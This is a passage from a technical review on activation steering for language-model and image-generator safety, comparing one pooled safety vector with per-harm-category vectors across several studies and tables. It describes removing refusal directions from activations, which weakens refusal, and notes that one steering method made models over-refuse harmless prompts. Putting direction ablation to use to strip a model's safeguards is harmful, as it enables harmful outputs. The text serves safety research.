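The pooled direction does well, but the direction for the nearest single category does just as well in every case. Pooling still beats a typical neighbouring category, and it doesn't require the developer to know which category is nearest, which they can't know for a harm that nobody listed.

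We can also use the model to compare these results with those of Shah and colleagues, who found that one direction held at least 95% of the energy of 55 probe vectors in almost every layer. For $k$ equal-length vectors with a positive $r$, the top direction is that of their mean. Its share of the energy is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$, which is the square of the mean's similarity to any one of the vectors. A 95% share among 55 vectors requires an $r$ of about 0.95. For eleven directions with $r = 0.5$, the share would be only about 55%.

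Part of this gap comes from the choice of categories. Five of the eleven groups in the Gemma study aren't kinds of harm. The mean similarity is 0.55 over all pairs of groups, but 0.77 among the six safety and content-policy groups. If 55 vectors had that higher similarity, the top direction would hold 77% of their energy.

Differences in method could explain much of the rest. Besides reusing the same harmless prompts, Shah and colleagues trained their probes on what each layer's attention mechanism adds to the running sum at every token, whereas the Gemma study used the whole activation at one position. They also decomposed the weight vectors without first scaling them to equal length, so a few long, similar vectors could dominate the total.

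Two of their results suggest that the similarity of 0.95 reflects their setup more than the nature of harm. When they removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained, one direction again held at least 84% of the new vectors' energy (an $r$ of about 0.84). If the new probes had found what distinguishes each harm, they would have pointed in more varied directions. The researchers also grouped the 55 original vectors by similarity, and the groups' match with the dataset's broader categories of harm averaged 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Gemma directions, by contrast, split into one cluster for safety and content policy and another for requests that were ill-posed or beyond the model's abilities.

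The categories would still be distinguishable even if the true $r$ were 0.95. In the model, subtracting the mean from all 55 vectors leaves differences that spread evenly over 54 dimensions, so it would take 52 directions to cover 95% of what remains. An effective rank of 1 means the vectors share a large component, but a developer who wants to treat one harm differently has to work with the remaining differences.

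### Several directions can control the same behaviour

Two directions can be perpendicular and still control the same behaviour, so low similarity doesn't necessarily mean poor coverage, contrary to the model's assumption. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of computing them from average activations. They wanted directions that made refusal more likely when added and less likely when removed, with little effect on answers to harmless requests.

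They looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone of dimension $n$ contains every combination of $n$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$ with weights that are zero or positive:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model that they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that the weakest ones lost much of their effect as the dimension rose, though they lost less in larger models.

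The edges of a five-dimensional cone are the $r = 0$ case of the model with $k = 5$. The edges have zero similarity to each other, and their mean has a similarity of only 0.45 to each edge, yet each one controls refusal. However, these are directions for refusal in general. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised them all towards the same target answers and didn't match them to kinds of harm, so the cone isn't evidence of five harm-specific mechanisms.

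A developer doesn't need all five dimensions either. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested whether sets of two, three or five directions gave better control than a single direction. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models they tested, and directions built by different methods worked about equally well. Both findings can hold because many directions can each be enough on their own. When a model refused because it had been instructed to refuse everything, even five directions didn't control its refusals reliably.

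### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If two category directions are perpendicular, it's tempting to conclude that acting on one leaves the other alone. At the layer where the intervention happens, that's correct. Removing a unit direction $v$ from an activation $x$ doesn't change the activation's component along a perpendicular direction $u$:

$$u^\top(x - v\,v^\top x) = u^\top x \quad\text{if } u^\top v = 0$$

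But later layers compute their results from the altered activation, and those results can have a component along $u$. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with the usual difference-of-means refusal direction and a second refusal direction perpendicular to it. On 128 harmful instructions, they removed one direction from the activations and measured how closely the activations aligned with the other across layers. Removing either direction reduced alignment with the other in later layers.

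They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study, removing one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other:

$$\cos\!\left(x^{(l)},\lambda\right)=\cos\!\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(x^{(l)},\mu\right)=\cos\!\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu\right)$$

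By adding this condition to their search, they found several refusal directions that barely affected each other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once weakened refusal further, but removing more difference-of-means directions, taken from different layers, did not. This supports the view that the independent directions act on separate mechanisms.

A developer with one vector per harm can't assume that perpendicular vectors won't interfere with each other. It is safer to apply one vector and directly measure its effect on the harm categories the other vectors target. Khindkar and Povarova make the same point about their two refusal directions, which have a similarity of 0.25. When they removed each direction in turn, each removal mainly reduced its own kind of refusal. In that small experiment, the effects were about as separate as you would expect from the angle.

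### How well angles predict effects

A much larger test found only a weak link. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) computed directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He steered with each direction at a fixed strength and measured the change in the other six behaviours, at seven depths in each model, for a total of 1,176 measurements.

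The cosine similarity between two directions gave some indication of whether steering with one would raise or lower the other's behaviour, but almost none of how much. The rank correlation between similarity and effect was 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering, and it was positive in all four models. When only sizes were compared, ignoring signs, the correlation fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect depended more on depth. Its average across other behaviours peaked at about 0.036 (on a scale from 0 to 1) somewhat before the middle of the network, and was 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths.

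These behaviours aren't harm categories, and Raj measured them with two-option questions, so the numbers may not apply to harmful text. But they are a reason not to assume that a similarity of 0.74 means 74% of the effect. Gemma's refusal directions are another reason, because they have similar effects despite their different angles.

The direction that best detects something can be poor at controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B handles questions about invented places and people. They built two directions that each separated invented from real names almost perfectly, yet the two had a similarity of only 0.11. Adding the one computed from activations made the model refuse less and invent more. They also found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one didn't predict which behaviours are steerable.

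### Why a detector's best direction depends on variation

A detector has to separate two groups of prompts that each vary internally, so the difference between their means isn't all that matters. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses a standard formula that takes this into account:

$$v \propto S_W^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{harm}}$ and $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ are the two means, and $S_W$ measures how much activations vary within each group. Multiplying by the inverse of $S_W$ gives less weight to directions in which prompts differ for reasons unrelated to harm, such as length or style. The result equals the difference of means only when activations vary equally in every direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) states this condition for its own detectors.

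Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by one unit on each of two axes, so the difference of means is (1, 1). If the variance within each group is 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second, the best detector points along (1/9, 1). With normally distributed activations, it reaches an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the difference of means. A second harm could have the same difference of means but with the two variances swapped. Its best detector would point along (1, 1/9) and have a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the first.

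The gain in accuracy can be small in practice. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, the corrected direction beat the difference of means by only 0.5 to 0.8 F1 points. But the example shows why similarities between trained probes, like those for the 55 harms, aren't comparable with similarities between differences of means.

Trained probes can also find directions that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that least-squares probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to fit noise along axes where activations hardly vary. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how a probe tilts away from the feature of interest when a second feature overlaps with it. In that study, difference-of-means directions classified statements about as accurately as trained probes and had more influence on the model's output. A developer who wants one vector for both detection and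 steering therefore has some reason to start with the difference of means.

Uneven variation can distort the similarities between differences of means as well, because a few high-variance axes can make unrelated directions look alike. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) corrects for this with a "whitened" similarity, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations:

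$$\cos_w(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{(a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a)(b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b)}}$$

The similarities between Gemma's refusal directions are ordinary ones, so some of the resemblance between the hate speech and crime directions could come from axes that have little to do with either harm.

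## Does steering work better with one vector per harm or one for all?

The angles between steering vectors are a poor guide to their effects, so choosing between one vector and several requires experiments. In the few experiments that compare the two, using one vector per harm category works modestly better than using one for all. But this method also requires classifying each prompt by category, and part of the improvement comes from that classification rather than from the vectors.

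### How category-wise steering works

In 2024, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed steering with a separate vector for each harm, and Ghosh and colleagues refined the method a year later as SafeSteer. They take the output of the attention mechanism, averaged over all tokens, and compute its mean for harmful questions from one category and for a set of harmless questions. The vector is the difference between the two means, taken in the direction that points towards safety. They add it at every token in the layer it came from. Most of the best results came from layer 14 of 32.

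They also tried two ways of cleaning up the vector. The first, pruning, matches each harmful question with a harmless one and keeps only the half of the pairs whose activations differ most. They reasoned that a small difference means the model hardly separates the harm from the topic. The second has the model answer first and GPT-4 judge the answer, so a harmful question that the model handled safely no longer counts as an unsafe example.

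Ghosh and colleagues want a safe answer that stays on the subject, because a game character can't keep refusing to talk. Surprisingly, they report that steered answers stayed in context better when they used only the general-purpose harmless examples whose responses contained some form of refusal, rather than all the harmless examples. They also steered the plain Llama-2-7B with vectors from Llama-2-7B-chat, which has safety training. The steered model suggested some time in the sun when asked for insults for a pale person, but it still produced stereotypes when asked for jokes about Mexican people.

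### Results by category

The first tests used CatQA, a set of harmful questions with 50 per category. The researchers contrasted these with either harmless GPT-4 questions on the same topics ("matched") or ordinary Alpaca instructions ("generic"). Each cell gives the value before and after steering. A reward model scored helpfulness and coherence, typically from 0 to 4.

| Model and category | Unsafe, matched | Helpfulness | Coherence | Unsafe, generic | Helpfulness | Coherence |
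|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, adult content | 70% → 60% | 0.57 → 0.51 | 2.19 → 2.16 | 70% → 60% | 0.57 → 0.41 | 2.16 → 2.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, hate and violence | 80% → 65% | 0.66 → 0.28 | 2.21 → 2.12 | 80% → 0% | 0.66 → 0.73 | 2.29 → 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, physical harm | 80% → 55% | 0.78 → 0.69 | 2.41 → 2.31 | 80% → 0% | 0.78 → 0.93 | 2.29 → 1.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 0.54 → 0.65 | 2.45 → 1.44 | 87.5% → 0% | 0.87 → 1.00 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
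| Llama-3-8B, hate and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, physical harm | 80% → 0% | 1.07 → 0.50 | 2.93 → 1.95 | 80% → 0% | 1.25 → 0.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

Generic harmless data suppressed harm at least as well as matched data in all six rows, and in Llama-3-8B it also produced better text. The zeros for Llama-2-7B are weaker evidence of success, because a model that writes gibberish gives no harmful answers. The SafeSteer paper prints four randomly chosen answers from that model under generic steering, and three are strings of disconnected words such as "the the of". The reward model still rated Llama-2-7B as more helpful after steering in two of the three categories, so its scores don't reliably detect this failure.

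BeaverTails, a larger dataset, supplied 150 to 200 test prompts per category and its own generic harmless set. Steering cut Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers from 80% to 0.7% for child abuse, from 85% to 3.3% for terrorism and organised crime, and from 61% to 2.9% for hate speech. In the same categories, 58%, 48% and 32% of Llama-2-7B's answers were still unsafe after steering. Judging the answers first left Llama-3-8B with slightly more unsafe answers (3% to 7%) but better text. For terrorism, this method raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 1.79, while the plain vector raised it from 0.51 to 0.60.

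The conference version of the SafeSteer paper, *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), adds a comparison with rival methods. Llama-2-7B-chat steered with SafeSteer gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 7.3% of prompts, depending on the category. With contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard method that adds a vector computed from contrasting examples, the range was 2% to 31.3%.

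None of these experiments tests a vector pooled across categories, or applies one category's vector to another category. They show that a category's vector can suppress the harm it targets, but not that the vector has to be specific to that harm.

### What the success of generic harmless data implies

If generic instructions work as well as closely matched questions, the vector apparently doesn't need to separate harm from topic. It may be less specific than it seems, or specific to something other than harm.

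Suppose a model's activations held just three numbers: how harmful a question is, whether it is about sex, and whether it is about crime. A harmful sexual question is (1, 1, 0) and a harmful crime question is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting each from a harmless question on the same topic, (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), cancels the topic and gives (−1, 0, 0) both times, so a developer would need only one vector. Subtracting them from generic instructions at (0, 0, 0) instead gives (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and differ only in topic. The crime vector would push the characters in a crime game away from crime as a subject, including in harmless conversations that the studio wants to keep.

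Generic data can also make the vectors more alike, because they all then include any difference in style between the harmful questions and the Alpaca instructions. This probably happened with the 55 probes.

One pooled vector should do about as well as many if steering works mainly through a shared push towards ordinary, harmless instructions, but worse if it works mainly by making the model avoid the topic. Testing each category's vector on the other categories would help show which explanation is right.

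### One global vector against six in image generation

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, compared global and category vectors in image generators. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts in six categories, each pair describing the same scene with and without a harmful element. They averaged the differences in a language model's activations between the prompts in each pair, then translated the result into the activations of the image generator's text encoder, using a mapping fitted only to harmless text. For comparison, they also computed vectors in the generator's own encoder.

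Poppi and colleagues tested three versions on the generator Flux1-Schnell: a global vector from all pairs, six category vectors with equal weights, and six category vectors with "oracle" weights, which use the benchmark's labels to pick the right vector for each prompt. When images matched their prompts equally well, the oracle version produced the fewest unsafe images, and the equal-weight version fell between it and the global vector. They present this comparison only in charts, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

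Equal weighting is closer to the global method than it sounds. If category $c$ has $N_c$ of the $N$ pairs and a vector $v_c$, the global vector is

$$v_{\text{global}} = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\, v_c$$

If every category has the same number of pairs, this is exactly the equal-weight average. Any difference between the two comes from unequal category sizes and from translating and rescaling each vector separately. Each version steers the generator the same way for every prompt. Only the oracle version uses information about the prompt, so its advantage measures how much knowing the category helps.

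The comparison also depends on steering strength. If six vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, their average has a length of only 0.76, so a single category's vector steers more strongly than the average at the same setting. Poppi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the versions at similar image quality.

Their results for the global vector show how much quality a developer can lose. CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches its caption, and FID measures how far a set of images departs from reference images (lower is better):

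| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe | CLIP | FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 0.319 | 29.2 | 30.4% | 0.319 | 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% | 0.313 | 31.8 | 17.1% | 0.274 | 45.8 |
| Computed in the generator's encoder | 8.5% | 0.306 | 35.3 | 9.1% | 0.288 | 42.1 |
| Transferred from Llama-3.1-8B (rotation) | 3.8% | 0.308 | 34.4 | 0.2% | 0.249 | 73.5 |

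In Z-Image-Turbo, even a random vector nearly halved the rate of unsafe images, presumably because it degraded the images in general. The transferred vector lowered the rate to 0.2% but gave the worst image quality in the table, so some of that drop probably also comes from image degradation. In Flux1-Schnell, the random vector had little effect and the safety vectors reduced image quality less, so it is the better model for comparing global and category vectors.

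### The closest comparison in language models

No language-model study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared one vector for all harms with one vector per harm on the same data while keeping everything else fixed. The closest is *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a method called CAM-Steer on seven categories from BeaverTails, with 200 test prompts per category.

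CAM-Steer computes a safety direction for each category and also stores the average safe activation $s_k$ and the average unsafe activation $u_k$, all scaled to length 1. When a prompt arrives, it compares the scaled activation $z$ with both:

$$m_k = z\cdot u_k - z\cdot s_k$$

It converts $m_k$ into a risk score between 0 and 1 and combines the category directions in proportion to their scores. It then rotates the activation towards the combined direction, by a larger angle when the risk is higher. If every score is zero, it leaves the activation unchanged.

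Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response:

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector and one direction | 88.0% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Category directions, equal weights | 91.9% | 90.1% | 96.2% |
| Category directions, highest-scoring category only | 93.1% | 90.6% | 97.3% |
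| Full method | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |

The full method beat the single-direction version by 5.8, 4.8 and 1.3 percentage points. In Gemma, the gain is 18 prompts out of 1,400. This comparison changes both the detector and the direction, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the vectors. The equal-weight version helps separate the two effects, because its direction should be close to a pooled one. If it still detects each category separately, as its place in the table suggests, then better detection accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in Qwen and a little under half in Llama, and matching the direction to the prompt accounts for the rest.

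Knowing the right category doesn't guarantee a good result either. Wang and colleagues gave SafeSteer the true category of every prompt, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it still did worse on average than CAA, which they applied to every prompt alike:

| Category | Unsteered | CAA | SafeSteer with true category | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 71.5% | 79.0% | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| Drugs | 60.5% | 85.0% | 71.5% | 93.0% |
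| Financial crime | 62.5% | 86.5% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Privacy | 77.0% | 94.0% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Self-harm | 86.5% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| Sexual content | 88.5% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 98.0% |
| Violence | 60.5% | 85.5% | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| Average | 72.4% | 87.1% | 81.8% | 92.7% |

For sexual content, SafeSteer's own vector made the model less safe than no steering. One possible reason is that Llama-3.1 already refuses most of these prompts, and a method designed to avoid refusals could weaken that tendency. CAA made the model refuse too often. It scored 85% on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 96% for CAM-Steer.

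Some prompts also involve several harms at once. One request combined suicide with firearms. With CAA, the model offered crisis support but then gave dangerous information about guns, while with CAM-Steer it offered the support and withheld that information. On 628 prompts with two to five harms each, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 83.3% without steering, 87.3% with SafeSteer and 88.9% with CAM-Steer. A method that has to pick one category is at a disadvantage on such prompts, though SafeSteer and CAM-Steer differed by only ten prompts.

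### Choosing the right vector

In the SafeSteer tests and the oracle version of the image experiment, the researchers already knew each prompt's category. A deployed system has no category labels, so it needs a router, a detector that selects which vector to apply, to use the best vector for each prompt.

The figures of Xiang and colleagues for image guidance allow a rough estimate of how accurate a router has to be. Violent prompts led to harmful images 6.2% of the time under guidance away from violence and 34.6% under guidance away from hate. If the router picks the right category 90% of the time and chooses hate otherwise, the expected rate is 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 34.6 = 9.0%. The other rows follow in the same way, assuming that errors fall evenly across easy and hard prompts:

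| Router accuracy | Violent prompts, errors get hate guidance | Violent prompts, errors get no guidance | Sexual prompts, errors get hate guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 80% | 11.9% | 15.5% | 17.0% |
| 70% | 14.7% | 20.2% | 24.0% |
| Pooled guidance, no router | 13.6% | 13.6% | 48.8% |

Category guidance stops being worthwhile when the router's accuracy falls below

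$$p^* = \frac{H_{\text{wrong}} - H_{\text{pooled}}}{H_{\text{wrong}} - H_{\text{right}}}$$

where each $H$ is the rate of harmful images under that kind of guidance. For violent prompts, $p^*$ is 74% if errors lead to hate guidance and 84% if they lead to none. For sexual prompts it is only 34%, because pooled guidance works so badly on them. A developer with a good pooled safeguard therefore needs an accurate router to improve on it, while one with a poor pooled safeguard can gain from even a crude router.

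Real routers make many mistakes. CAM-Steer's risk scores distinguished prompts that contained a given harm from prompts that didn't with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86. Blending the vectors by score reduces the effect of these errors, which may be why the full method did better than using the highest-scoring category alone. Routers can also trigger steering on harmless prompts. On ordinary benchmarks, CAM-Steer intervened on none of the inputs in Qwen, 3.8% in Llama and 16.2% in Gemma, though most of these interventions were weak.

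A developer can avoid using a router by leaving one or more category vectors on all the time. This suits a product with one narrow concern. But if every category's vector is on, their sum is applied to every prompt, and that sum is a general vector.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional steering puts the decision first. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two kinds of vector. A condition vector $c$ represents a kind of prompt, and a behaviour vector $v$ produces refusal. The method measures how closely the activation $h$ lines up with its own projection onto $c$, and adds $v$ only if the result passes a threshold $\theta$:

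$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(In some layers the comparison runs the other way, and a search over the training data picks the layer, threshold and direction.)

Using a single condition vector, built from 45 kinds of harm, to trigger a refusal vector raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7% in Qwen 1.5 Chat, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 2.2%. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Adding the refusal vector without a condition made the models refuse harmless prompts as well. So a general condition vector combined with a general refusal vector can work well when the goal is to refuse everything harmful.

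Lee and colleagues also built separate condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice, and combined them into rules such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse". Every rule uses the same refusal vector, which they computed from ordinary instructions paired with typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, so it isn't specific to any harm. Using one refusal vector makes sense given Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal directions from different harms have much the same effect. If the response is a refusal, only the condition vector needs to be specific. Separate steering vectors are easier to justify when the developer wants a safe answer suited to the subject.

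Conditional steering has limits. When Lee and colleagues combined rules that add refusals in some categories with rules that remove them in others, the added refusals became less reliable. Lee and colleagues also reversed a condition so that the model refused everything outside one category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories. Conditional steering also doesn't help every model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded safely to 69.1% of harmful prompts with conditional steering, compared with 72.4% without steering.

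An all-or-nothing trigger is also fragile near its threshold. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a gate that takes any value from 0 to 1. At each layer, a small classifier estimates how much each token's activation $t$ resembles unwanted content, and the method mixes the original activation with the steered one, $T(t)$, accordingly:

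$$t' = (1-g)\,t + g\,T(t)$$

where $g$ is the classifier's output. An uncertain classifier then causes a weak intervention instead of a full one or none. They report a better balance between reducing toxic text and keeping the model useful than conditional steering with a fixed trigger achieves.

For the studio with the crime game, the simplest design from this work is a hate-speech detector that triggers a general refusal vector. The characters could still discuss robberies, as long as the detector can distinguish a villain's threats from hate speech. If the studio wants the villain to stay in character instead of refusing, the same detector would need to trigger a hate-speech vector like SafeSteer's.

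## Does acting on one harm make another worse?

In image generators, safeguards that each target one harm can interfere with each other. Guiding a generator away from one harm may leave another unchanged or make it slightly worse, and guiding it away from every harm at once can lose most of the effect. In language models, the known side effects come largely from changes in refusal, so a steering vector is more likely to make many harms better or worse together than to reduce one while worsening another.

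### Conflicts between harms in image generators

Xiang and colleagues use the term "harmful conflict" for cases in which the guidance directions for different harms diverge, oppose each other or cancel out. In their main experiment, guidance away from hate led to slightly more sexual images. They repeated the test with two other keyword lists, one with seven broad terms and one with 42 detailed ones. They also tried SAFREE, which strips harmful meaning from the prompt's numerical representation before generation, and a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3. The table shows how often 500 sexual prompts led to harmful images:

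| Guidance away from | Default keywords | Broad keywords | Detailed keywords | SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 72.6% | 50.2% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 32.9% | 58.2% | 68.8% | 40.4% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 12.2% | 2.8% | 32.6% | 7.8% |
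| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 18.6% | 28.2% | 41.0% | 13.2% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 42.9% | 25.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% |

The evidence that hate guidance makes sexual images more common is fairly weak. The rise in the main experiment was 26 prompts out of 500. In two independent samples of that size, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, though using the same prompts in both runs probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The rise disappears with the detailed keywords and in Stable Diffusion 3. The broad-keyword result is hardly a replication, because both lists probably use the single word "hate" for that category.

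The table gives much stronger evidence that guidance for the wrong category has little effect, and that pooling weakens guidance for the right one. Guidance for the right category beat pooled guidance in all five columns, usually by a wide margin. So a studio that adds a hate-speech safeguard to its image tool has more reason to worry that sexual images will continue as before than that they will increase.

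On violent prompts, by contrast, every kind of guidance helped in all five settings. Matching guidance always helped most, followed by pooled guidance. Even guidance away from illegal activity cut the rate from 52.8% to 18.6% with the default keywords.

### Misalignment and averaging

Xiang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is misalignment. If the direction for hate differs from the direction for sexual content, moving an image away from hate doesn't move it away from nudity and may move it closer. The second is averaging, in which the combined directions partly cancel and push too weakly against any one harm.

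To look for misalignment, they computed each category's direction at several stages of image generation and plotted them in three dimensions. Some arrows pointed in opposite directions, and their arrangement changed from stage to stage. However, the plots use principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the vectors' average first. If seven directions are all equally similar to each other, subtracting their average leaves vectors with pairwise similarities of −1/6, even if the originals nearly coincided. Diverging arrows in these plots are therefore weak evidence that the original directions oppose each other.

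They measured averaging more directly by computing the cosine similarity between the pooled direction and each category's direction. On sexual prompts, the pooled direction had a notably low similarity to the direction for sexual content, as expected under the averaging explanation.

The wording of the keyword list may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Of the 20 default keywords, about nine concern violence or injury, such as "blood", "weapons" and "brutality", and only three or four concern sex, so a direction built from the whole list will tend to reflect violence more than sex. Replacing the keywords with synonyms cut the harmful rate under pooled guidance from 25.2% to 14.8% on T2VSafetyBench, a collection of harmful prompts. Part of the apparent conflict between harms therefore comes from a poor keyword list.

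The researchers also used NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, to check images from sexual prompts, but Q16, which responds to many kinds of disturbing content, to check those from violent prompts. Making a violent image tamer in almost any respect can stop Q16 from flagging it, while NudeNet will stop flagging a sexual image only if the guidance covers the body. A control that guides images away from something harmless, such as furniture, would show how much of the improvement on violent prompts comes from altering the image in general, as the random vector did for Poppi and colleagues.

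### Picking one category at each step

If pooling causes the trouble, a generator could consider every category but steer away from only one at a time. Xiang and colleagues built a method that does this, called Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance. At each step $t$, it computes how the keywords $c_i$ for each harm, and the user's prompt $c_p$, change the generator's noise prediction for the half-finished image $z_t$:

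$$g_i=\epsilon(z_t,c_i)-\epsilon(z_t), \qquad g_p=\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t)$$

Here $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction without any text. At each step, the method picks the category whose $g_i$ has the highest cosine similarity to $g_p$ and applies ordinary safety guidance for that category alone, so the category can change as the image forms. A version for SAFREE chooses only once, picking the category whose removal takes the most out of the prompt's representation.

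The researchers compared this with pooled guidance and with a simpler router, in which a language model reads the prompt and picks a category once, before generation starts. The table shows the rate of harmful images on three collections of prompts:

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Pooled guidance | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% |
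| GPT-4o picks once | 11.6% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3Guard picks once | 14.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% |
| New choice at each step | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Choosing at each step gave the lowest rate on all three, with almost no change in image quality. On I2P, it cut harmful images relative to pooled guidance by 61% for sexual content but by only 1% for harassment, so pooling had made little difference for harassment. On T2VSafetyBench, the synonym list alone achieved about two-thirds of the improvement.

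The language models did worse than pooled guidance on Unsafe Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to misclassified prompts and to the fixed choice. The first cause is consistent with the earlier estimate of how much a router's errors can worsen results. Their own method avoids a separate router but takes longer because it needs a noise prediction for each category. With seven categories, an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0, and each extra category added about a second. SAFREE's version added almost no time.

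### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers had already seen unexpected links between harms in a language model. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers turned 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias and politics, up or down one at a time while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range.

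One feature was active in text about gender bias. Turning it up from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the feature wasn't particularly active in discussions of age. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature for immigration itself. Anthropic points out that the researchers had labelled features by the text in which they were active, which may not match how the features affect the output.

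In the gender result, both bias scores rose together, so a developer who turned the feature down should expect both to fall. That effect is off-target, but it would help someone trying to reduce bias. The result therefore doesn't support the warning people often cite it for, that acting on one bias worsens another.

Two broader features did better. Turning up either the feature for neutrality and impartiality or the one for multiple perspectives and balance tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. At a setting of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ, while the neutrality feature may have reduced it slightly. These are the most encouraging results for a general intervention in this early work, but they come from only 29 features out of millions,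 with ten sampled answers per question. A model that picks the neutral option more often on a multiple-choice test also won't necessarily write less biased text.

In later work on bias, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) found that steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. A single bias score can hide this difference, because it can also improve when the model stops giving relevant answers of any kind. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions and so links unrelated behaviours.

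### Side effects across nine areas of behaviour

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of such side effects. They used 18 datasets to measure nine areas of behaviour, including refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They tested five ways of computing and applying steering vectors on three main models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In each run, they steered one area and measured the rest.

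They call the side effects "entanglement" and summarise them as

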